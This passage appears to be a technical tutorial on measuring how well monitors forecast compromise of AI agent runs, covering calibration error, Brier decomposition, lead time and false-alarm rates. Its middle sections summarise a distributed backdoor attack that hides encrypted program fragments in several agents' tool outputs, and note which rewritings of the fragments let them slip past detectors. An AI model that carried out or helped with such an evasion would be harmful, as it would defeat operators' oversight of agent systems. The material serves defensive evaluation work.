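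With q = 0.3, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a report of 0.3, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 0. Mean absolute error is not a proper score. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is 0.42 for the honest report of 0.3 and only 0.30 for a report of 0. A monitor tuned to minimise absolute error would therefore report every risk below one half as zero. Most agent runs carry a small risk of compromise, so the monitor would lose nearly all of its ability to warn of it.

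### Calibration error with five bins and with two

Calibration compares a forecast with how often compromise follows it. In the ideal definition, which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states for a binary event, ECE is the average distance between the forecast f and the true frequency among all runs that receive that forecast:

ECE = E[ |P(y = 1 | f) − f| ]

No two of the ten runs have the same forecast, so the data give no frequency for any single value. The usual way out is to group similar forecasts into bins. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), used ten bins and the formula

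ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |ȳ_b − f̄_b|

where bin b holds n_b runs with mean forecast f̄_b, and ȳ_b is the share of them that ended in compromise. Five bins of equal width give the following result.

| Bin | Runs | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | I, J | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | F, G, H | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
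| 0.4 to 0.6 | E | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | C, D | 0.700 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| 0.8 to 1 | A, B | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| Total (ECE) | | | | | 0.210 |

With two bins, the same forecasts look three times better.

| Bin | Runs | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | E to J | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
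| 0.5 to 1 | A to D | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Total (ECE) | | | | | 0.070 |

The difference arises because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. On average, the forecasts were too low for C and D and too high for A and B. With five bins both errors count, but the wider bin combines them and leaves a gap of only 0.05.

Binned ECE can miss large errors when forecasts that are too high and too low fall in the same bin and cancel out. Suppose a monitor forecasts 0.6 for 100 runs, of which 80 end in compromise, and 0.8 for another 100, of which 60 do. The true ECE is 0.2, and the monitor gives the higher forecast to the group with fewer compromises. If a single bin covers 0.5 to 1, the mean forecast and observed frequency are both 0.7, so the binned ECE is zero.

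A reliability diagram plots the bin table, with the mean forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. With two bins, the points at (0.25, 0.17) and (0.80, 0.75) both lie just below it, so the forecasts are slightly too high. With five bins, the points zigzag across the diagonal. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* notes that ECE doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low, a difference the diagram shows. Each point should be labeled with its number of runs, since a bin with one run otherwise looks the same as a bin with a thousand.

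Brier's 1950 paper contains the data for such a diagram, from 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed half of the forecasts of 80% or more and 29% of those between 40% and 59%. The forecasters ranked the occasions well but gave probabilities that were too high. Brier suggested they could correct this by adjusting their scale.

### How far the choice of bins moves the result

Equal-width bins can end up almost empty, as *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) points out. In the five-bin table, run E is the only run in its bin and accounts for more than a fifth of the ECE. Rare events make this worse because nearly all forecasts fall in the lowest bin, leaving only a handful of runs in each of the upper bins, where the alarms are. Equal-count bins avoid this problem by putting the same number of runs in each bin. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*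 uses 15 equal-count bins for this reason.

Equal-count bins don't remove the dependence on how many bins there are:

| Binning of the ten runs | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.070 |
| Two, equal width or equal count | 0.070 |
| Three, equal width | 0.130 |
| Five, equal width | 0.210 |
| Five, equal count | 0.280 |
| Ten, equal width | 0.270 or 0.290 |
| One per run | 0.340 |

The table gives two values for ten bins because a forecast exactly on an edge, such as G's 0.30, can go into the bin above or the bin below. In the bottom row, where every run has its own bin, ECE equals the mean absolute error. In the top row, where all the runs share a single bin, it equals the difference between the mean forecast of 0.47 and the base rate of 0.40. That difference, 0.07, is the lowest ECE that any binning of these runs can give.

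The choice of bins has a smaller effect in larger datasets, but it still changes ECE. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested equal-width bins on synthetic classification data and found that ECE varied by up to 0.02 between 5 and 50 bins. Stated confidence is more sensitive to the choice because it clusters on a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for its confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and most responses were values such as 90, 95 or 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed ECE by up to about 13% of its value. An operator who uses stated confidence as an uncertainty signal will probably see the same sensitivity. If the model gives only a few distinct values, treating each one as its own bin is simpler.

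The ECE sweep sets the number of bins by a rule, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it. The sweep adds bins for as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method. On the ten runs with equal-width bins, the sweep stops at three bins, because with four the observed frequency is lower in the top bin than in the one below it. The resulting ECE is 0.130.

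### A perfectly calibrated monitor can score worse

The ten runs provide no evidence that the monitor is miscalibrated, even though its ECE of 0.210 looks poor. If the ten forecasts were exactly right, so that a run forecast at 0.95 really had a 95% chance of compromise, and so on down to J, chance would still leave gaps in the bins, because two runs can't produce an observed frequency of 0.90. Over all possible outcomes, the ECE of such a perfectly calibrated monitor would average 0.227 with five bins and 0.148 with two. The monitor's actual values, 0.210 and 0.070, are both lower.

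ECE is biased upward because it adds up absolute values. If the observed frequency is too high by chance in one bin and too low in another, both errors count as miscalibration. The bias shrinks slowly as the number of runs per bin grows. In a bin of 100 runs with a true compromise rate of 10%, a perfect forecast still differs from the observed frequency by about 0.024 on average.

Debiasing estimates this chance contribution and subtracts it. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, the correction was only about 0.005 on an ECE of roughly 0.43. Debiasing needs enough cases in every bin, and *h-calibration* (2025) applies it only to equal-count bins because sparse equal-width bins made the computation unstable.

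Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, do without bins. They sort the forecasts, take each run's error y − f, and average the products of neighbouring errors:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁)

When forecasts in some range are all too high, neighbours tend to miss in the same direction and the products of their errors are positive, whereas chance misses give products that average near zero. The result estimates the mean squared calibration gap, so it isn't on the same scale as the ECE values above. For the ten runs it is −0.056. The true value can't be negative, and the accompanying test rejects perfect calibration only when the estimate is well above zero, so this method finds no miscalibration either. The basic formula assumes that no two forecasts are equal, which rarely holds for stated confidence, but the paper includes an extension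 for ties.

Chatterjee and Barber restate an earlier proof that no estimator of the squared version of ECE works for every distribution of the data, however large the sample. If the forecasts cover a small range around 0.5, some distribution makes the estimator's average wrong by at least 0.125. In such distributions, the true frequencies jump up and down between almost identical forecasts. For smoother distributions, which are more plausible for a monitor, the bias of rankECE shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

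An evaluator can also fit a logistic curve to the outcomes, with the log-odds of the forecast as input, and report its slope and intercept. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports both alongside ECE because they don't depend on bins. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean good calibration, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. The study also computes calibration separately for each group of held-out images, since pooling groups with different disease rates lets overestimates in one cancel underestimates in another. The same could happen with an agent monitor if an evaluator pooled web browsing with tasks that attackers rarely target.

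### Two quantities called ECE

Many classification papers use the name ECE for a different measure, which compares a classifier's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied this top-label version to classifiers that choose among many classes. It found that a 110-layer image network was far more confident than accurate, while a small older network was well calibrated, and this finding did much to revive interest in calibration. The top-label version is still common, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* defines ECE this way.

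To apply top-label ECE to the monitor, we turn each forecast into a decision. Runs A to D count as "compromised" because their forecasts are above 0.5, and the rest count as "safe". The confidence in a "safe" decision is one minus the forecast, so run J has a confidence of 0.95. Eight of the ten decisions are right, and the mean confidence is 0.77. With five bins, the top-label ECE is 0.160, compared with 0.210 for the binary version. With two bins, it is 0.030, compared with 0.070.

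The top-label version can also miss the error that matters most to an operator. Suppose a monitor forecasts a 0.9 probability of compromise for 100 runs, of which 80 are compromised, and 0.1 for another 100, of which none are. It overstates the risk by 0.1 in both groups, so the binary ECE is 0.1. Top-label ECE uses the probability of the predicted outcome, which is 0.9 for all 200 runs. The prediction is correct for 80 of the first 100 runs and all of the second 100, an accuracy of 0.9, so the top-label ECE is zero. ECE for agent compromise should therefore compare the predicted and observed frequencies of compromise, and a paper should state that it uses this version.

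### Splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score contains a calibration component, which Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) separates from the rest. With the same bins as before and base rate π,

BS = Σ_b (n_b / n)(f̄_b − ȳ_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / n)(ȳ_b − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first term, reliability, is the squared counterpart of ECE, and despite its name, lower is better. The second, resolution, is high when compromise rates differ widely between bins. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, is the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate, and the monitor can't change it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score splits in a similar way.

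For the two bins of the ten runs:

- reliability = 0.6 × 0.0833² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.00517
- resolution = 0.6 × (0.1667 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.4)² = 0.08167
- uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Together they give 0.00517 − 0.08167 + 0.24 = 0.1635, which is 0.0165 less than the actual Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe explain the shortfall in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008). Murphy's formula is exact only if all forecasts in a bin are equal. Otherwise we must add the variance of the forecasts within the bins and subtract twice their covariance with the outcomes. The variance here is 0.0165. The covariance term is zero because the two bins' contributions cancel. In the lower bin, the one compromised run has a forecast slightly above the mean, while in the upper bin the compromised runs have a lower mean forecast than safe run B. With both terms included,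 the sum equals the actual Brier score of 0.180.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) derives reliability and resolution as differences between Brier scores, which makes them easier to interpret. If the monitor replaced each forecast with the mean of its bin, 0.25 or 0.80, it would score 0.1635. If it used the observed frequencies, 0.167 and 0.75, it would score 0.1583. The difference, 0.0052, is the reliability term, which is how much recalibration could lower the score. Resolution is the base-rate forecast's score, 0.240, minus 0.1583.

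An operator can use this to decide what to fix. Zhu and Ebert write in notes on weather forecasting that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. A monitor with poor reliability needs recalibration, which takes little effort, but one with poor resolution needs a better signal, and the model's uncertainty may not contain one for agent compromise.

Reliability and resolution depend on the bins, as ECE does. With five bins, reliability rises from 0.005 to 0.072 and resolution from 0.082 to 0.123, although the Brier score remains 0.180. Stephenson and colleagues propose combining the within-bin terms with resolution to make it more stable. This worked on 4,928 sea surface temperature forecasts, where the three traditional terms alone had overestimated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins. It doesn't help with these ten runs, where the combined term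 doubles from 0.065 to 0.132. Bins with few runs inflate reliability, and since the Brier score and the uncertainty are fixed, the combined term must rise by the same amount.

Estimating the gain from recalibration on the same runs also overstates it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that decomposing a sample's score gives an overly optimistic estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. The frequencies 0.167 and 0.75 fit these ten runs perfectly because they were calculated from them, and new runs would have different frequencies.

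Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error by fitting a recalibration map on one part of the data, applying it to the rest, and measuring how much the score improves there. With the Brier score, the improvement under the best possible map is exactly the squared calibration error. They also devise a proper score for which this improvement equals ordinary ECE. A fitted map can at best match the ideal one, so the estimate is too low on average. In a benchmark where they knew the true error, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for binary forecasts. Because the estimate is biased downward, a value clearly above zero probably indicates real miscalibration, which makes it useful alongside binned ECE.

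### Good scores from useless forecasters

*Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* notes that ECE ignores how well the forecasts separate the cases, so it isn't a proper score. Four forecasters for the ten runs illustrate this.

| Forecaster | AUROC | ECE, two bins | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 0.792 | 0.070 | 0.180 | 0.25 |
| The monitor with every forecast halved | 0.792 | 0.165 | 0.213 | 0.11 |
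| Always 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | −0.67 |

A constant forecast of 0.4 has a perfect ECE, so anyone who chose a monitor by ECE alone would prefer it to the real monitor. But it gives every run the same score, so an operator can't use it to decide which run to stop.

A classifier can rank cases almost perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Naeini and colleagues trained one on simulated data, and on 1,000 test cases it had an AUROC of 1.00 but an ECE of 0.14. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.00 after rounding. Platt scaling gave an ECE of 0.15 because a logistic curve did not fit the shape of these scores. Recalibrated probabilities therefore need their own check on held-out data.

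The Brier score penalizes both the constant forecast and the halved ones, but it can mislead when compromise is rare. If one run in 1,000 ends in compromise, a monitor that always forecasts zero never warns of anything, yet its Brier score is 0.001, which looks excellent on its own. The constant base-rate forecast scores 0.000999, so the monitor's skill is slightly negative. A report should always print the base-rate reference beside the Brier score.

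A monitor can rank runs usefully and still have a very poor Brier score. When we counted each safe run ten times, the base rate fell to 0.0625 and AUROC stayed at 0.792. The monitor's Brier score was then 0.186. Forecasting zero for every run would score 0.0625, and forecasting the base rate for every run would score 0.0586. The monitor's skill relative to the base-rate forecast was −2.17 because its forecasts still suited a base rate of 40%.

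We can correct the forecasts for this shift with Bayes' rule. The odds of compromise before any forecast have fallen from 4:6 to 4:60, so we multiply the odds of each forecast by 0.1. Run A's forecast drops from 0.95 to 0.66 and run B's from 0.85 to 0.36. The Brier score improves to 0.0585, almost equal to the reference value. The corrected monitor could still help an operator choose which runs to check first, but its probabilities would be hardly better than forecasting the base rate for every run.

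## A payload spread across several agents: measuring lead time

Run A's forecast of 0.95 contributes the same amount to AUROC and the Brier score whether the compromise follows one step later or forty. An operator who wants to stop the run needs to know how much time is left. To measure this lead time, an evaluator has to record the step at which the monitor raises its alarm and the step at which the attacker succeeds.

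Suppose that the monitor updates its forecast after every step and raises an alarm the first time the forecast reaches 0.6. These are the four runs that end in compromise:

| Run | Injection step | Alarm step | Compromise step | Detection delay | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 3 | none | 8 | none | missed |

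Run B also crosses the threshold but stays safe, so it counts as a false alarm.

Lead time is the compromise step minus the alarm step. Detection delay is the alarm step minus the injection step. Together they equal the number of steps the attack takes:

lead time + detection delay = compromise step − injection step

In runs A, C and D the monitor reacts one step after the injection. The lead times differ because the attacks take 7, 3 and 2 steps. The same monitor would therefore have longer lead times on a benchmark with slower attacks, even though it would react no faster.

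The forecast after step 5 uses everything up to the end of that step, so run D's lead of one step leaves only the moment before the agent's next action. A negative lead means the alarm came after the compromise.

### Misses and the mean lead

The mean lead over the three attacked runs with an alarm is (6 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 3 steps. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.7, the alarms on A and C come at the same steps and the false alarm on B remains, but the monitor misses D, whose forecast never gets above 0.65 before the compromise. The mean lead rises to (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 steps, although the monitor catches one fewer attack and detects none of them earlier.

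This is selection bias. A higher threshold cannot make an alarm come earlier, but it can drop runs with short leads from the average. Counting each miss as a lead of zero corrects for this, and the mean then falls from 2.25 steps to 2.

For an operator, a more useful figure is the share of all compromised runs in which the alarm comes at least r steps ahead:

S(r) = (compromised runs with a lead of r or more) / (all compromised runs)

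At the threshold of 0.6, S(1) is 0.75, S(2) is 0.5, and S(3) to S(6) are all 0.25. These values add up to 2.25, the mean lead with misses counted as zero. An operator who needs two steps to react gets enough warning in 2 of 4 compromises. The higher threshold doesn't change that figure, because D's single step of warning was already too short for this operator.

Lead time also means little without a false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alarm at step 1 of every run would have leads of 8, 6, 5 and 7 steps and miss no compromised run, but it would interrupt all six safe runs, while the monitor in the example interrupts one.

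### Twelve steps of warning

Measuring lead time on real agents requires a log of when each attack entered and when it succeeded. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that produces such a log. A manager agent divides the user's task among three sub-agents, each with its own tools. Four of the tools attach an encrypted fragment of a program to their normal output, so no agent holds the whole program. After the agents finish, a component outside them collects the fragments, joins them and runs the program.

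The log records the step at which each fragment arrives and whether the program was assembled and run at the end. Each arrival is an injection. Compromise here is the assembly, which always comes after the last step, so the lead time is the number of steps left in the run when the alarm goes off.

The researchers collected 2,082 runs with five language models and two sets of tools, one for querying a database and one for calling weather, news and geography services. No fragment arrived in 1,101 runs. In another 553 runs, fragments arrived but the program never ran, and in the remaining 428 the program ran. Only those 428 count as unsafe, which matches the compromise label used here.

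The main detector is a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. It uses 22 statistics of the run so far, mainly the entropy of the text that the tools return and the share of that text's characters that belong to the alphabet used to write out encrypted data. This entropy measures how varied the text's characters are. It is not the model's token entropy, and nothing in the detector measures the agents' uncertainty.

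The researchers trained one version of the detector on prefixes of every length and set its threshold so that about 1% of runs without fragments would raise an alarm. This version flagged 99.5% of the 428 successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left.

Much of that lead comes from the design of the attack. The median alarm came at step 1, and fewer than 1% of alarms came before the first fragment, so the first fragment must have arrived in the opening step in roughly half of the attacks or more. Assembly happened only after the run ended, and runs averaged 14 steps, so nearly the whole run lay between injection and compromise. Fernandez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that could assemble itself unseen during the run would remove this margin. The margin also depends on a trusted software layer that can stop the agents' memory from reaching the assembling component.

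The result is much worse with an earlier landmark. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the fragments in the logs as ordinary English words and removed all length features from the detector. This version, trained on complete runs, still flagged 98.6% of successful attacks before the end of the run. But it flagged only 22.3% before the fourth fragment arrived and completed the program in the agents' memory, so most alarms would have come too late if the program had run at that point.

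### Noticing odd text

A detector that follows a run from its start might be expected to piece the attack together from several steps. To check this, Fernandez Arias and colleagues also tested a detector that saw only the latest tool output. With a false-alarm budget of 1% on runs without fragments, the two compare as follows:

| Fragments | Length feature | Run so far: attacks flagged | Latest output only: attacks flagged |
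|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 99.3% | 100% |
| Encrypted | No | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Rewritten as words | Yes | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| Rewritten as words | No | 44.4% | 30.4% |

A detector needs only one tool output to spot an encrypted fragment, because encrypted text is conspicuous wherever it appears. Earlier steps help only when the detector can use neither the encryption nor the length of the output. Even then, the detector that saw the whole run so far beat the single-step detector on all five models with the database tools, but did worse on four of the five with the other tools. Any claim that a monitor benefits from following a run over time needs a comparison with a detector that sees only one step.

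The agents' own uncertainty might not have reacted to this attack. The encrypted text contains no instruction, and the agents go on with their tasks as usual. Detectors that look for suspicious behaviour did badly for this reason. AgentDoG, a model trained to judge the safety of agent runs, flagged 91.8% of all runs, safe or not. An earlier defence compared a model's output-token distributions with and without an attack's trigger. Fernandez Arias and colleagues judge it insufficient because this attack's effect is spread thinly over many ordinary steps. Their reasoning casts doubt on uncertainty signals too, but it is not a test of them.

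### What counts as a false alarm

The detector with 12 steps of lead raised an alarm on 1.1% of runs without fragments. Its false-alarm rate was 27.6% over all 1,654 safe runs, which include the 553 failed attacks. That is about 456 false alarms, about 12 of them on runs without fragments. The other 444 or so were on failed attacks, so the detector flagged about 80% of those attacks.

The researchers also trained a version on complete runs only, and it reacts later than the prefix-trained version. They report its results at three thresholds, shown here alongside those of the prefix-trained version.

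| Detector | Attacks flagged | Median alarm step | Median steps left | False alarms, no fragments | False alarms, failed attacks | False alarms, all safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on prefixes | 99.5% | 1 | 12 | 1.1% | about 80% | 27.6% |
| Trained on complete runs, threshold 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 30.7% | 10.5% |
| Trained on complete runs, threshold 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
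| Trained on complete runs, threshold 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

In the ten invented runs, raising the threshold increased the mean lead. Here it shortens the median lead from 5 steps to 3, because the remaining alarms come later. The median still excludes missed attacks, which are 14% of all attacks at a threshold of 0.9.

The table also shows that the prefix-trained detector's alarm at the first step detects that a fragment has arrived but barely predicts whether the attack will succeed. Of the 981 runs with fragments, 43.6% ended in compromise, compared with about 49% of those this detector flagged. The version trained on complete runs, at a threshold of 0.9, raises its alarm only at step 11, but about 90% of the runs with fragments that it flags end in compromise. The prefix-trained detector's extra nine steps of lead therefore come from detecting injection rather than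 from predicting compromise sooner.

Alarms on failed attacks are useful to an operator who wants to remove poisoned tools, so the relevant false-alarm rate for that operator is 1.1%. The relevant rate for a study of compromise prediction is 27.6%.

### Good ranking, no alarms

All of these results come from detectors trained on both sets of tools. Fernandez Arias and colleagues also trained the classifier on one set and tested it on the other, this time scoring complete runs. They report AUROC and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a fixed threshold:

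F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Training and test data | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of tools, mixed | 0.988 | 0.886 |
| New tasks, same tools | 0.983 | 0.891 |
| Trained on API tools, tested on database tools | 0.864 | 0.000 |
| Trained on database tools, tested on API tools | 0.896 | 0.647 |

An F1 of 0.000 means the classifier flagged almost none of the attacks on the database tools, although it still ranked them well above safe runs. Normal database output looks different from the API output in the training data, so the scores shifted and the old threshold no longer fit them.

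Halving the forecasts of the ten runs has the same effect and leaves AUROC unchanged. The highest forecast is then 0.475, below the threshold of 0.6, so there are no alarms and no lead times.

A language model fine-tuned on the raw text of the runs performed better under the same change of tools. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.886, but its F1 was 0.531.

The problem also occurs when the attacks change and the system stays the same. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) simulated reconnaissance by groups of up to 10,000 scripted clients rather than language-model agents. Each client sent a few harmless-looking requests, and together the clients mapped out a service. One detector caught every attack that used either of the two strategies in its training data, but only 3% of attacks that used one of five new strategies. Its AUROC on the new strategies was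 still 0.748.

If the monitor's scores still rank attacks above clean tasks in the new environment, it may need only a new threshold. An operator could set that threshold by running the agent on clean tasks there, without collecting any attacks. But those runs would show only how often the monitor raises a false alarm, so the operator would still need attacks to measure how many it catches and how early.

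### Theft, exposure and containment

Some studies measure lead time relative to the harm itself. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) describes a detector for human employees who steal data and tests it on activity logs from 4,000 users, five of them malicious. Its most relevant measure is the share of malicious users caught before they first take data out. This is S(r) with any positive lead, and every missed user lowers it.

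At best, the detector caught 28.3% of thieves in time while flagging 1.54% of benign users. In a group of this size, that means flagging about 62 innocent employees and catching an average of 1.4 thieves in time. Each decision drew on recommendations from 25 simulated reviewers, three of them under hostile control. With nine hostile reviewers, the share of thieves caught in time fell to 17.5%.

The same study reports timing as the intervention time minus the theft time, so a negative number means an early alarm. Every mean and median it gives for the detector is positive. Even at the lowest threshold, with three hostile reviewers, the intervention came an average of 0.55 days after the first theft.

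The study also claims detection "1.7–4.5 days earlier", but that is relative to a version of the same detector that assumes fully rational insiders, so it is not a lead time over the theft. At the setting with the 4.5-day improvement, the average intervention still came 2.88 days after the theft. A third detector in the study reacted quickly once the monitoring period began, but on average its alerts came within about two hours of the theft.

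Because the attack does its damage gradually, Tavakkoli and colleagues measure exposure, the share of the service's resources that the clients have revealed so far, rather than timing a single moment of compromise. They use exposure at alarm or end, which is the exposure when the alarm is raised or, if the detector misses the attack, the full exposure at the end of the run. They include missed attacks because averaging over detected attacks alone would favour a detector that misses most attacks but catches a few very early, the same selection bias as in the mean lead.

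| Detector | AUROC | Attacks detected | Median delay | Exposure at alarm or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score without graph features | 0.842 | 28.9% | 0.70 s | 6.16% |
| Simple weighted score | 0.828 | 32.1% | 0.90 s | 6.15% |
| Cumulative sum | 0.787 | 36.1% | 1.11 s | 4.89% |
| Combined cumulative sum | 0.752 | 29.3% | 35.74 s | 5.69% |

The detector with the highest AUROC and the shortest delay in this table let the clients learn the most. The lowest exposure belongs to the cumulative sum, which adds up weak evidence from one window of requests to the next:

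Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Λₜ)

Λₜ is positive when the latest window looks more like an attack than normal traffic. The combined cumulative sum took about 50 times as long as the fastest detector but allowed less exposure. It caught 85.7% of attacks by the largest groups and none by groups of 10 or 100 clients. At the measured speed of the service, the largest groups needed about two minutes to send all their requests, so an alarm after 36 seconds came before most of the attack.

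Exposure would suit an agent that leaks a customer database one record at a time, but not the resignation letter, where the damage comes all at once.

None of these measures includes the time it takes to respond. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, defines time to contain as the moment at which an automatic switch or an operator stops the incident minus the moment at which it began. The survey recommends measuring it in drills, for example by putting an agent into an endless loop and timing the shutdown. It also recommends reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. If the incident begins at injection,

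time to contain = detection delay + response time

The response prevents the compromise only if it takes less time than the lead.

### Steps and seconds

Most studies of agents count steps, but response time is measured in seconds or minutes. An agent may read six short files in ten seconds and then spend twenty minutes on one step that runs a test suite. Run A's lead of six steps could therefore be shorter in seconds than run D's lead of one step.

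*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that spread from one agent to others and reports the share detected within five turns of injection. This limits the detection delay but doesn't show whether the attack had already succeeded when it was detected. During successful attacks, an average turn took 18.6 seconds on one benchmark and 29.8 seconds on the other, so five turns take about 93 or 149 seconds. An appendix starts the count at the onset of the cascade, when the attack begins to spread, instead of at injection, so a detector may meet the limit under only one of the two definitions.

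One of their baselines flags messages with unusual perplexity, which doesn't measure the agents' own doubt. Within five turns, it caught 7.6% of attacks in one agent framework and 4.5% in another. Their own detector, which tracks how agents influence each other, caught 79.2% and 75.3%.

Step counts are even harder to interpret when agents work in parallel. The three sub-agents in the backdoor study run at the same time, so if they split the remaining work evenly, 12 steps would take as long as four consecutive steps. Even if the steps ran one after another, at 18.6 seconds each, all 12 would take less than four minutes. That is far more time than an automatic stop needs, but an analyst who takes 15 minutes to open an alert would be too late.

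The monitor also takes time. Asking the model for ten sample actions at each step may take longer than the step itself, and an agent that doesn't wait for the result will already have started its next step. Tavakkoli and colleagues distinguish exposure at the request that triggers the alarm from exposure when the monitor raises it. If the monitor has a backlog, the second value is higher.

Pausing the agent at every alarm solves much of this, because the lead time then only has to be longer than the time needed to pause. The analyst can take 15 minutes to decide, but every false alarm delays a legitimate task for just as long.

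### Twenty chances to be wrong

False alarms add up over a run, which is how a 1% chance per step came to 39% of safe runs over 50 steps. For an independent chance q at each of n steps, the rate per run is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per step, the chance over a 20-step run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. To keep the chance per run at 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.05%.

Steps in a real run aren't independent, because a score computed over a growing prefix changes slowly. A safe run with a high score at step 8 will probably still have one at step 9. If 1% of safe runs cross the threshold at each of 20 steps, the share that cross it at least once could be as low as 1%, if the same runs cross every time, or as high as 20%, if no run crosses twice. An evaluator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate per run on complete runs, because it can't be calculated from the rate per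 step alone.

Repeated checks also produce lead times by luck. Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random, with a 1% chance at each step, regardless of what the agent does. If every compromise came at step 21, the monitor would warn of 18.2% of them, with a mean lead of almost 11 steps. A long lead is evidence of a useful signal only if the monitor flags a clearly larger share of compromised runs than of safe runs of the same length.

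Tavakkoli and colleagues set their thresholds to account for repeated checks. They ran each detector over 299 streams of harmless traffic and recorded the highest score from each stream. They used the third-highest of these 299 maxima as the threshold, so at most two of the harmless streams exceeded it. In the final test, the four detectors in the exposure table each raised an alarm on one or two of 160 harmless runs. The method works only if future runs are about as long as the ones used to set the threshold, since a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

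Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the signal has stayed high for several steps, but this shortens the lead time. When Venkatesh and colleagues lengthened the confirmation period from 3 turns to 10, the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 74.1% to 77.3%, but the share caught within five turns fell from 72.1% to 65.4%.

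## Recalibrated confidence on Tau2-Bench: why both kinds of measure are needed

The alarm thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 in the lead-time example were arbitrary. An operator would do better to derive the threshold from the relative harm of a false alarm and a missed compromise, but that works only if the forecasts are on the right scale. AUROC and average precision can't be used to check this. Dividing the ten forecasts by ten leaves both unchanged, as halving them did, but almost doubles the Brier score.

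| | Original forecasts | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Average precision | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.350 |
| ECE, five bins | 0.210 | 0.353 |
| Cost with an alarm threshold of 0.2 | 4 | 16 |

All ten forecasts now fall in the lowest bin, so the ECE is the difference between their mean, 0.047, and the 40% of runs that end in compromise, which is 0.353.

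### What the wrong scale costs

The last row assumes that a false alarm costs 1, a missed compromise costs 4 and a correct decision costs nothing. If a run has a probability p of compromise, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × 4. The alarm is cheaper when 1 − p < 4p, which means p > 0.2. In general, the best threshold is

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

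With the original forecasts, this rule raises an alarm on runs A to H, which catches all four compromises and gives four false alarms, for a total loss of 4. After the division, no forecast reaches 0.2, so the monitor misses all four compromises and the loss is 16. Stopping every run without using a monitor would give a loss of only 6.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this rule and notes that it can be best to act as if the less likely outcome were true. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, four out of five alarms at a forecast of exactly 0.2 are false, but raising them leaves the operator no better or worse off on average.

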